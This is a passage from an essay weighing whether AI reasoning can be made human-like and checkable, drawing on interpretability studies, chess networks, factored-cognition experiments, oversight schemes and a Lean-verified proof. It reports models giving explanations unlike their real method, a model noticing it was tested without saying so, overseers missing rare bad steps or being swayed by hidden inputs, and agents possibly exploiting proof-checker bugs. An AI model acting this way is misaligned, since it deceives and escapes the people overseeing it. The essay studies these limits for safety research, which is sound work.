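*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, answers short prompts. The units in a model's layers, called neurons, are hard to interpret because each often seems to respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a stand-in that approximately reproduces the model's calculations using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at any time. A feature often corresponds to an idea that people can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. For each prompt, the researchers drew a graph of which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the answer.

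The graph describes the stand-in model, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, the researchers suppressed or boosted groups of features in the real model and checked whether its answer changed as the graph predicted.

In one prompt, the researchers asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered Austin. According to the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which led to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Haiku answered Sacramento, so the middle step did affect the answer. But the graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. The model was working out the answer and remembering it at the same time, so a supervisor who wants to know which of the two a step does may find that it does both.

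### Adding 36 and 59

Children learn to add 36 and 59 by starting on the right. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1. Then they add 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9, so the answer is 95.

Haiku added 36 and 59 by doing two calculations in parallel. One estimated the sum as near 92 by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60. The other used only the last digits, and found that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Haiku combined the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92, without carrying a digit.

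When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method, including carrying the 1. They traced that conversation too and found the same parallel features. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text but learns to do arithmetic by a separate process, so its explanation needn't match the method it used.

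Haiku's method differs from the schoolbook one, but people can understand it. Many people also know the sums of single digits by heart, and someone checking a restaurant bill might well estimate the total and then look at the last digit. A teacher could explain the whole method in ten minutes, so it isn't one of the unteachable leaps of logic that Leahy worried about.

Haiku could still fail in unfamiliar ways. A pupil who forgets to carry the 1 answers 85. If Haiku's estimate were 101 instead of 92, the same method would give 105, an error that forgetting to carry wouldn't produce. A teacher who believed Haiku's explanation would look for the wrong kind of mistake.

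Haiku also used the feature for adding 6 and 9 where few people would think to add. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helped it predict the year of publication. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998. The arithmetic is easy, but it only helps someone who remembers when *Polymer* started. Broad recall did change the method here, because almost anyone would have looked up the date instead.

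### A rhyme chosen in advance

The language model Haiku writes one token at a time, but it sometimes plans a rhyme before starting the line. In one case, it was completing a couplet whose first line was about someone who saw a carrot and had to "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then influenced the words leading up to the rhyme, including "like", which set up a comparison with a starving rabbit.

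The researchers also took 25 other poems and inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. In 70% of cases, Haiku wrote a line ending in the inserted word. Poets often choose the rhyme first and write towards it, so this looks like a human method that the model picked up without anyone programming it.

Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tools missed the rest or Haiku doesn't always plan. The graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Researchers recognise a feature by matching it to an idea they already have, so prompts that the model handled by a method unlike any human one would probably be among those they couldn't explain.

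### What newer tools can see

Later work suggests that models also have something like the human distinction between thoughts people can put into words and processing they can't. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a small set of internal patterns in Claude that the model can report and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. Each pattern is linked to a word. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), when someone asks Claude what it is thinking about, it tends to name the words whose patterns are active. This arrangement emerged in training without anyone designing it. Gurnee and colleagues compare it to the way people can describe a plan but not how they keep their balance, and they take no position on whether models experience anything.

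The striking resemblance is in how a model organises its processing, not in which method it uses for a given problem. It still gives researchers a way to look for intermediate results. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) reports that an improved version of the technique more reliably found the intermediate values that models use in reasoning, though the result is preliminary.

Another tool translates a model's internal state into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a set of internal numbers in words and another copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description. Leaving out important information makes the reconstruction worse, so the descriptions become more informative during training. But the training doesn't directly reward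 true descriptions, and the two copies could in principle use words in a way that only they can decode. The researchers therefore checked their case studies with other methods. In some of these cases, Claude Opus 4.6 internally represented that it was being tested but didn't mention it.

The parts of a model may also be less strange than researchers feared. In 2023, a project that Nick Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the AI company Goodfire, estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of the neurons in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B have one main job. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on what counts as one job. Even if the estimate is right, familiar parts can combine into an unfamiliar method. For example, every feature in Haiku's addition has a clear label,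 but the method is not the one children learn.

Researchers can also find order where there is none. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because of a statistical error, the standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that common tools can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and so have learned nothing. Their warning extends to some methods that intervene in a network. The experiment that changed a model's answer from Austin to Sacramento by altering one intermediate step is harder to dismiss, because the answer changed in the specific way the explanation predicted.

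In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had shifted away from trying to explain a model's mechanisms completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team now favours work that could help with safety within 18 months. Complete explanations have proved difficult, but tools that translate a model's internal activity into text work well enough that Anthropic uses them in its monitoring. They aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

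Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This leaves researchers with more unwritten reasoning to find. They can sometimes show that a particular answer came from a particular method, but nobody can yet certify that all of a leading model's steps are human-like.

### Good at chess, but for which reasons?

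Chess is a useful test for comparing people, conventional programs and neural networks. It is also Conjecture's own example of what "the same reasons" means. A strong human player recognises promising moves and works through a few likely replies, whereas Deep Blue relied mainly on search.

Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in 2024 that a network can play chess very well without this kind of search. They took 10 million games from the chess site Lichess and used Stockfish, a leading chess program, to score the moves available in each position. They then trained a network with 270 million weights to predict the scores. The network scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without generating any of the opponent's replies. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster strength.

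Stockfish produced the scores by searching through possible continuations, so much of the thinking behind what at first looks like a master's intuition took place before the network played a game. Block's lookup machine is similar, in that its programmers did its thinking in advance. But the network can't simply be looking up positions, because most games soon reach a position that nobody has played before.

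A network can also look ahead without a search program. Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, another strong program, with its usual search switched off. They chose puzzles in which the first move works only because of a later one, such as giving up a piece to deliver checkmate after the opponent takes it. Altering the network's internal numbers for the square where the later move would land worsened its choice of first move far more than altering those for most other squares. In positions where Leela found a single best line, the researchers could also use its internal numbers to predict the move it would play after the opponent's reply, with 92% accuracy.

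Leela therefore considers at least some future moves within one forward pass, as a person does when they think "if I go there, they take, and then I win". The experiment doesn't show that Leela compares many lines systematically or looks ahead in every position.

These results are awkward for Conjecture. Deep Blue's method is the least human of the three, but its programmers could explain it completely. Leela's recognition and short look-ahead are closer to how people play, but researchers had to dig for evidence of them in millions of numbers. Conjecture wanted systems that are both human-like and understandable, and in chess the two can pull in opposite directions. (The company admitted that its approach might cost performance. It noted that AlphaZero, a learned system, was stronger than Deep Blue and in some sense simpler, although Deep Blue had needed far more specialised human work.)

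Neither network has knowledge of anything but chess, but both have much more experience of it than people do. Someone who played ten games a day for 60 years would play about 219,000, so the 10 million games in Ruoss and colleagues' training set equal about 46 such lifetimes. Vast experience of one subject may help a network recognise good moves without calculating them, but chess masters also improve this way.

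### Predicting people is harder than being one

AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2023 essay, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, that a model trained on human writing need not learn to think like a human writer. Training rewards a model for predicting what comes next in a text, which can be much harder than writing the text.

Suppose a web page lists numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. One line reads 8,633, 89, 97. The person who made the list could easily choose two primes and multiply them. A model predicting the page from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to work out which primes produced it. This takes some work for small numbers, and for very large ones no known method is practical on an ordinary computer. Yudkowsky used the example to argue that nothing about the task limits a predictor to the intelligence of the people it predicts, though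 he didn't expect models to succeed with large primes.

Predicting more ordinary text can also require knowledge that its writer didn't need. A physicist can report a measurement by reading it off an instrument, but a model has to know some physics to predict the number. Across the internet, the model has to predict what chemists, poets and people arguing about football write, and no single writer has all the abilities that would help with this.

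*Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) compared people with language models at predicting text from the web. In one experiment, people guessed each next token. In another, they judged how likely different tokens were. People did consistently worse than even GPT-3 Ada, a small model by the standards of the time. This is partly because people don't spend years practicing the task, but it means that even small models use a skill at which people are poor whenever they write a token.

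Yudkowsky's argument shows that training can reward superhuman abilities. It doesn't show that models acquire them or would need alien methods to do so. A model that can't factor a number can spread its guesses over many primes and score slightly worse. The best way to predict a person's next sentence may often be to follow their reasoning. For example, a human poet would have chosen the rhyme in the couplet before the rest of the line, and a predictor does better if it does the same. The training objective favors human methods where they predict well and other methods where those predict better. This fits the mixture of methods that researchers found in Haiku.

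### A model of human choices

The most ambitious evidence for human-like thinking comes from Centaur, a model that Binz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025. They wrote out the results of 160 psychology experiments as text, covering over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people. Many of the experiments involved gambling, memory or learning from rewards. The team then trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice. They trained extra weights equal to only about 0.15% of the model's size, so most of what Centaur uses must come from the original language model.

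Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data more accurately than the original model did. In nearly every experiment, it was also more accurate than the specialised theories psychologists had developed for the task. It still predicted choices well when researchers changed an experiment's cover story, for example from spaceships to flying carpets. After training, its internal activity also matched recordings of human brain activity more closely.

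A model that predicts both people's mistakes and their successes seems promising for a CoEm, which is supposed to fail in human ways. But critics soon found cases where Centaur didn't perform like a person. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall a list of 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. When they asked about reaction times, it could answer one millisecond, which is impossible for a person.

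The digit test shows that a model trained specifically to behave like people can stop resembling them when a task calls for superhuman memory. The digits were in Centaur's prompt, where a language model can refer back to every token, so the test didn't depend on stored knowledge. Leahy thought human reasoning had to be simple because people can hold only about seven things in mind, a limit that language models don't have.

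Wei Liu and Nai Ding raised a different objection, also in 2025. They replaced the instructions in some of the experiments with an order to choose option A. A person would have chosen A, but Centaur often still picked the answer people had given under the original instructions. It had apparently learned which answers tend to be right in these experiments and could predict them without using the instructions. Under the four readings of "human-comparable", Centaur is good evidence that a model can reach the same results as people in familiar experiments, but weak evidence that it uses the same method.

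### People can't explain themselves either

Defenders of cognitive emulation can reply that people fail a strict test of method too. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. When asked why, nobody mentioned position. Haiku's account of carrying the 1 is much the same error, since it describes a sensible method that the model didn't use.

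In the Clearer Thinking interview, Leahy grants that intuition is opaque but argues that people overrate it because they like stories about lone geniuses. He thinks most science happens on paper, between people and in institutions, so it has to be put into words. A discovery can begin with a hunch that nobody understands, but it has to become something a colleague can learn and repeat.

The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan wrote down thousands of results, mostly without proofs, and often nobody could tell how he had found them. Other mathematicians spent decades proving them, and they are now part of ordinary mathematics. If science can accept results found by Ramanujan's methods, it can probably accept results found by a language model's, provided that each comes with an argument that stands on its own.

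That condition is easy to meet for 36 + 59, because anyone can check the sum by carrying the 1, however Haiku did it. It is much harder to meet for judgements. If a model decides that a witness seems unreliable, there may be no proof to examine, and a supervisor has to rely on the model's stated reasons being the real ones. Leahy raises this problem with GPT-4, which he says gives a plausible story when asked why it did something, but a completely different one if you delete the first and ask again. The trace he wanted from a CoEm wouldn't solve this, because when a decision happens inside a language model, the trace can record only the model's input and output.

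People have the advantage of sharing their blind spots. Once psychologists know that shoppers favour the stockings on the right, a shop can rearrange its displays in a way that works for most customers. A list of language models' errors would need revising whenever a new model learned a different method.

### Where the unfamiliar methods come from

Haiku would still add 36 and 59 along two paths on a slower computer, so speed in the ordinary sense doesn't explain its method. Broad knowledge doesn't explain it either. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues trained a tiny network only to add numbers, as if on a clock with 113 hours, where 112 plus 2 is 1. They found that it turned each number into an angle and combined the angles using trigonometry. So even a network without broad knowledge can use a method that almost nobody would use for addition.

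Training rewards right answers regardless of how a network gets them. When adding, people carry digits because they can hold only a few in mind and have to work through the sum in order. A network can do many calculations at once without writing anything down between them, so there is little reason to expect it to learn the same procedure.

Broad recall changes the method in fewer cases. It gave Haiku a shortcut to the answer "Austin" and let it work out a journal's date by adding to a year that few people know. Speed contributes indirectly, by making it possible to train a network on 10 million annotated games or do billions of calculations for each token. But a model with only a schoolchild's knowledge and speed would probably still not use schoolbook addition in a single forward pass.

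## Whether people can still check the steps

Anyone can confirm that 36 + 59 is 95 without knowing how Haiku worked it out. Defenders of cognitive emulation could therefore weaken the second premise of the safety argument, so that a step may use any method, speed or amount of knowledge as long as a person can verify the result. This requirement is often much easier for people to meet. For example, checking a factorization by multiplying two primes is far easier than finding the primes from their product.

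The weaker premise does less to support the third one, that the system stays within the human range, because checking may protect people from wrong answers but doesn't limit what the system can do. A person with a computer could confirm the factors of a number too large for any known method to factor, and would learn something alarming about the system by doing so. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Leahy imagined an alien from the future bringing a "GPT-17" that writes programs on request. He advised against running them, and urged caution even for users who could read the code.

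### A trace that people can open

Leahy illustrates what a CoEm should offer with the example of a user who can't program and asks for a program. GPT-4 might return what the user wanted, something different, or code with a malicious part, and the user couldn't tell which. A CoEm would return the program with a causal trace, which records the decisions that led to the program and the evidence for each one. The user could "double-click" on any claim to see the facts and inferences behind it, and then open those in turn.

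Suppose a CoEm concludes that clause 14 of a lease breaks the local tenancy law. Someone checking its reasoning might find two claims, that the clause lets the landlord keep the deposit for ordinary wear and that the statute forbids this. They could then check the first claim against the text of the clause and the second against the relevant section of the statute.

A model asked afterwards to justify its verdict could write the same two claims, but like Haiku's account of carrying the 1, they might not describe what it did. In a causal trace, the software records what it passes to each step as the work happens. People can also test the trace by changing the evidence. If they swap in a statute that allows such deductions and the verdict stays the same, something missing from the trace must have produced it, perhaps a remembered answer. The trace still omits any premise that a model uses within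 a call but doesn't write down.

Leahy thought such traces were possible because an unbroken chain of human reasoning already lies behind his computer. He admitted that following the whole chain would take a massive amount of work, which nobody would want to do every time.

People who buy a computer don't have to check its parts themselves, because they can rely on the thousands of engineers who checked their own parts while making them. But when a CoEm produces a long trace, no person has looked at any of it yet.

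### A hundred hours of reading

If a CoEm makes 1,000 model calls to finish a job and each call writes 2,000 tokens, it produces 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, to read them all. At 100 tokens a second, each call takes 20 seconds, so a system that runs 100 calls at a time finishes the job in under four minutes.

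Reading a reasoning step is easier than judging whether it is correct. Experts may have to recheck their own work before they can tell whether they or the model is right, as happened with GPT-6 Astra's physics answers.

In Conjecture's roadmap, people can review the code before it runs, watch and pause it while it runs, or study the trace afterwards. Someone watching a four-minute job could read about 1,000 of the 1.5 million words before it ended. To let people check its steps, the system would have to stop and wait at important points, which would slow it down.

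A supervisor could also read a sample. In three hours, they could get through 30 of the 1,000 calls, chosen at random. If b of the calls contain a serious error, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is roughly:

P = 1 − (1 − b / 1,000)^30

With 100 bad calls, the chance that a sample includes at least one is about 96%. With ten it falls to 26%, and with only one it is 3%. Sampling can therefore show that a system makes many errors, but it is likely to miss a single bad step, which in many jobs is enough to spoil the result. These figures assume that the supervisor recognises an error on reading it.

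Breadth is a problem for that assumption. If the trace covers tenancy law, building physics and the side effects of a mould treatment, no supervisor is likely to know all three. The obvious solution is to divide the steps among specialists, which would also shorten the reading, since a hundred people could get through the trace in an hour.

But people can check each step correctly and still miss an error in the reasoning as a whole. Suppose an AI is planning treatment for an eight-year-old with an infection. In one step it concludes that a drug is the right treatment for adults, and in another it works out the standard adult dose. A doctor correctly approves the first step and a pharmacist correctly approves the second, but neither notices that the patient is a child.

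### One step per judge

The research organisation Ought tested this kind of divided checking with people, without using any AI. It studied "factored cognition", or splitting a hard task among people who each see only a small piece of it. In the experiment (Ought, 2020), judges had to decide whether claims about Roger Ebert's film reviews were true, without reading the reviews.

An expert read each review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built the best case for the claim out of smaller claims, each backed by short quotes. A second expert added quotes that undermined the case. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged every step, and if their combined estimate for any step was too low, the original claim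 counted as false.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of a case with smaller claims and quotes | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Checking in isolated steps therefore did better than guessing. It let through only one false claim but rejected more than half of the true ones. However, the figures overstate the method's accuracy because Ought chose the cut-offs after seeing the results. With two other reasonable settings, the most detailed version was 59% and 55% accurate. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and for most steps their average estimate was above 50% even when the claim was false.

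With a more ordinary cut-off, the judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight cases they had not noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting steps showed that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but not that the reviewer wanted the politics to spread. In fact, the reviewer wanted the film's artistic treatment of history to spread. The second expert couldn't point out the gap because the rules allowed only quotes, and a quote can't show that something is missing.

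This makes it less likely that checkers will notice a model's unstated premises. To notice one, a checker has to work out what the model left out, which is hardest for someone who doesn't know the subject.

True claims failed for a different reason, which is that no short quote can convey the effect of some passages. For example, a reviewer may spend two paragraphs describing the scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word. Ought expected larger trees of claims to help, and hoped that untrained judges could eventually spot-check experts' arguments in fields they didn't know. The experiment was too small to show whether this would work, and it didn't even establish a clear difference between its two more detailed versions.

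People who work in short turns have a similar problem. In an informal relay experiment, participants each spent a few minutes on a maths or programming problem before passing it on. One of them made good progress when the notes ended with a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. At other times the notes were ten pages long, and reading them took the whole turn.

### Small enough to secure

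William Saunders, one of the researchers on the film review experiment, had earlier distinguished two answers in Paul Christiano's work to the question of how much each checker should see. Christiano proposed that a person, called the overseer, should answer hard questions by handing parts of them to AI assistants. Developers would then train a new model to do what the person and the assistants do together, and repeat the process with the new model as the assistant.

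In high-bandwidth oversight, the overseer has between 15 minutes and a day for each piece of work and can look at as much of it as time allows. They can use their common sense and everything they have learned on the job. But a misleading argument or a threat hidden in one input might turn them against the system's purpose. If the system uses many copies of a model trained to act like that person, the same input could turn all of them against it.

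Low-bandwidth oversight shows the overseer only small inputs from a fixed, limited set, so developers can look for dangerous ones in advance. Christiano guessed that a set of 10^8 inputs would probably be safe and that a set of 10^30 probably would not. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^8 two-word phrases and 10^28 seven-word phrases. At one input a second, a person could examine all 10^8 inputs in about three years.

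Overseers who see only small pieces of a task can't use most of their expertise. Saunders noted that people translate sentences less well when they see only fragments of the text. With so few possible inputs, developers could even write down the person's response to each one and use the list instead of the person. The list would be a version of Block's lookup machine small enough to build.

Christiano described a game that shows what such work might look like. Two players argue in front of a judge about what a picture contains. One says it shows a cat because the animal has pointy ears. The player says an ear is pointy because two lines meet at about 60 degrees, and the argument moves to smaller and smaller details until the players disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Each step is easy to check, but people don't recognise cats this way. Saunders concluded that AI trained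 under low-bandwidth oversight wouldn't really learn to reason from people. People would first have to work out explicit methods of reasoning, which the AI would then learn.

For cognitive emulation, this means that making steps smaller makes them more human-like only up to a point. A lawyer's half-hour with a lease is well within the high-bandwidth range, and has to be, because a clause may look odd only to someone who has read the others. If developers cut the lease into seven-word pieces, each piece would be safer to handle, but the lawyer's experience would be of little use. Conjecture's argument relies on that experience, so a CoEm would probably need the larger steps, even though a clever enough text could mislead whoever checks them.

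### Seventeen million lines

Mathematicians can use a computer to check enormous arguments completely, in tiny steps. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People could do this by hand in theory, but there are far too many steps. Lean is a language for writing such proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, which requires no understanding of the subject.

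On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed.

The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, it had no accompanying paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that only one file contained any comments. At five seconds a line, a person would need about 12 working years just to read the proof. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio observed that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, so no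 single specialist could have judged all of it.

The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they established:

- Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is correct. Experts in Lean and number theory had already examined it carefully.
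- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people reported.
- The theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of those checkers went through the whole proof in less than 28 minutes.

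People had only two files left to read. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* shows that these contain everything the proof claims, and that the other 175,185 only support them. Lean's kernel also checked for the kind of gap that Ought's judges overlooked, since it rejects any step that needs a premise the author hasn't supplied. Lean can also list every assumption a theorem depends on, and this one used only Lean's three standard axioms.

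People who rely on a proof checker still have to trust it. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, and people began to wonder whether an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner hasn't seen an agent try this without being told to. The Lean community responded by encouraging many independent checkers, and Breitner wrote one with a formal proof that the checker can't accept a false proof, as long as ordinary set theory is sound. Both safeguards were in place for the Riemann hypothesis.

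Volunteers then tried to shrink the proof. Automatically deleting unused code would have removed at most about 8% of it, and the trimmed version never compiled. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that it proves the same theorems. The shortest proof is not the easiest to follow, since the edition meant for human readers has 300,000 lines.

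Rubinstein is also writing a guide in the style of ordinary mathematics, with the help of three AI tools. Two days after the announcement, the guide was 265 pages long and still relied on 13 hypotheses it didn't prove. Mathematicians therefore knew the result was true before they could explain why.

For a CoEm, that would be only a partial success. The checks give people better grounds to trust this proof than they have for most human proofs, but they don't make its steps teachable, which is what Leahy wanted from human-like reasoning. People also can't learn from the checks what else Claude could do.

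### Where judgement comes back in

Checking by computer works because mathematicians agree on what counts as a valid step and can state the result exactly. But even mathematicians can misstate a result. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. This version is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it. If a slip instead made a statement easier to prove, Lean could accept the proof, and only a person who understood what the theorem was supposed to say would notice.

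The Riemann hypothesis was a fortunate case, because Mathlib already contained a trusted statement of it. A person would have to go through more than 10,000 lines of definitions to read one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem. The company Axiom announced a computer-checked classification of the finite simple groups, in which about 5,600 lines of definitions determined what the theorem meant. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. He thought Axiom's proof of the statement was the best evidence that the statement was right.

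Outside mathematics, people often can't agree on the statement to be verified. For a computer to verify that a clause in a lease is unfair, someone would first have to define "unfair" precisely enough for a program, and lawyers argue about that definition in court. In Ought's experiment, the experts chose claims about film reviews that they thought were clear, but several turned out to be ambiguous.

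Many jobs mix both kinds of work, so the fallback is more useful than these examples suggest. Software can confirm that a quoted clause is in the lease, that the statute is in force and that the rent is added up correctly. If it could check nine of every ten calls in the 1,000-call job, the 100 hours of reading would fall to ten.

AI models can help with the rest by pointing out possible errors, since confirming an error is usually easier than finding it. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Torres reports that readers who used AI models found problems in it within hours. But when a model finds nothing wrong with a judgement, the supervisor doesn't know whether the judgement is sound or the model missed the same flaw as the model that made it. The ten hours that software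 can't take over would also consist mostly of judgements, the kind of step on which Ought's judges disagreed.

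## Building models with less knowledge or less speed

Developers could avoid some of this checking by building models that don't have superhuman recall or speed. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed this in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*. They call an AI artificially stupid at a task if its designers deliberately limited it to match a person. Video game designers already did this to make games playable. A computer-controlled enemy could hit the player with every shot, so designers make it miss the first one to show the player where the attack is coming from.

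Trazzi and Yampolskiy thought that more than 10 gigabytes of storage would be unsafe, because that is roughly enough for an offline copy of Wikipedia. They preferred a limit closer to 10 million bits, which Turing had considered practicable. That is less than the 2019 estimate of 12.5 million bits for an adult's knowledge of English. A language model with 7 billion parameters, at the usual 16 bits each, takes up 14 gigabytes and would exceed even the 10-gigabyte limit.

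They suggested a working memory with room for only two or three pointers to items in long-term memory. They also wanted deliberate delays, so that the AI would spend about 100 milliseconds on a complex image, as a person does, and longer on decisions with more options. Under Hick's law, a finding from psychology, the time people take to choose among n equally likely options grows linearly with log₂ n, so going from 8 options to 16 adds as much delay as going from 4 to 8.

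Another proposal was to copy human biases. The planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a job will take, was supposed to stop an AI from successfully planning a takeover. This seems a weak safeguard, since people with the same bias have carried out many coups.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy recognised that limits on hardware aren't enough. The brain didn't evolve to be efficient at every task, so an AI with better algorithms could do more than a person with the same number of operations per second. It might also buy extra computing power online. They also admitted that such a heavily constrained system might not be generally intelligent. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) describes their approach as tuning an AI's hardware to match a person's. Conjecture's "logical" emulation is nearly the opposite, because it allows any hardware as long as the reasoning is human-like.

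### A fair speed for StarCraft

DeepMind had to choose human-like limits for AlphaStar, a program that played the strategy game StarCraft II. Players command armies in real time, and professionals make several hundred clicks and key presses a minute. In matches that DeepMind revealed in January 2019, AlphaStar beat each of two professionals five games to none. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either opponent, and took about 350 milliseconds to react.

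Many players replied that the average was misleading. Professionals repeat or waste many of their clicks, while AlphaStar's were precise, and in decisive fights it acted far faster than its average. The rules allowed these bursts. One rule limited AlphaStar to 50 actions in any five seconds, a rate of 600 a minute, but it could use most of the 50 in a single second. It could also take in everything visible on the map at once, whereas a person has to move the camera. A version that had to move the camera lost its one exhibition match.

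The version DeepMind described in *Nature* later that year had a lower cap of 22 actions in any five seconds, not counting duplicates, and had to use the camera. A professional player approved the new limits. AlphaStar still ranked above 99.8% of active players, but DeepMind acknowledged that the program's actions were still hard to compare with a person's, because a computer can switch between precise actions from one moment to the next.

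### Reading as much as a child hears

Knowledge looks easier to limit than speed, because developers can give a model less to read. In BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, researchers train the best model they can on about as much text as a person might encounter. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit at 100 million words for one track and 10 million for another. According to *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023), these limits reflect an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. A child at the top of that range hears about 100 million words by age 14. Alibaba's Qwen3 models were trained on about 270,000 times that amount of text.

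BabyLM models learn grammar much better than they learn about the world. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) compares three models trained on 10 million words. The models chose the grammatical sentence from a pair 65% to 72% of the time, but scored only 49% to 51% on a test of basic world knowledge, where guessing gives 50%. Among models trained on 100 million words, the best score on the knowledge test was 59.5% as of *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026). A 14-year-old knows far more about the world than these models do, partly from looking around and trying things. The organisers added a track with pictures in the second year, but *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry in it beat the baseline models.

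A human-sized amount of text therefore leaves a model with much less than human knowledge. The training isn't human-sized either, because BabyLM competitors can go through the text ten times and, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes, the rules don't limit computation. In the second year, entries that used more computation tended to do better. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) says that language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much text as children and still do worse than people on many tests. A developer can't yet train a lease-checking model on so little text.

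### Leaving out a topic

Developers can also keep most of the text and remove only what they don't want the model to know. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. A program searched every document for terms from a blocklist. The strictest version discarded any document with at least two of these terms, which removed about 8% of the main training text. In a gentler version, a small language model checked some of the flagged documents and put back those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

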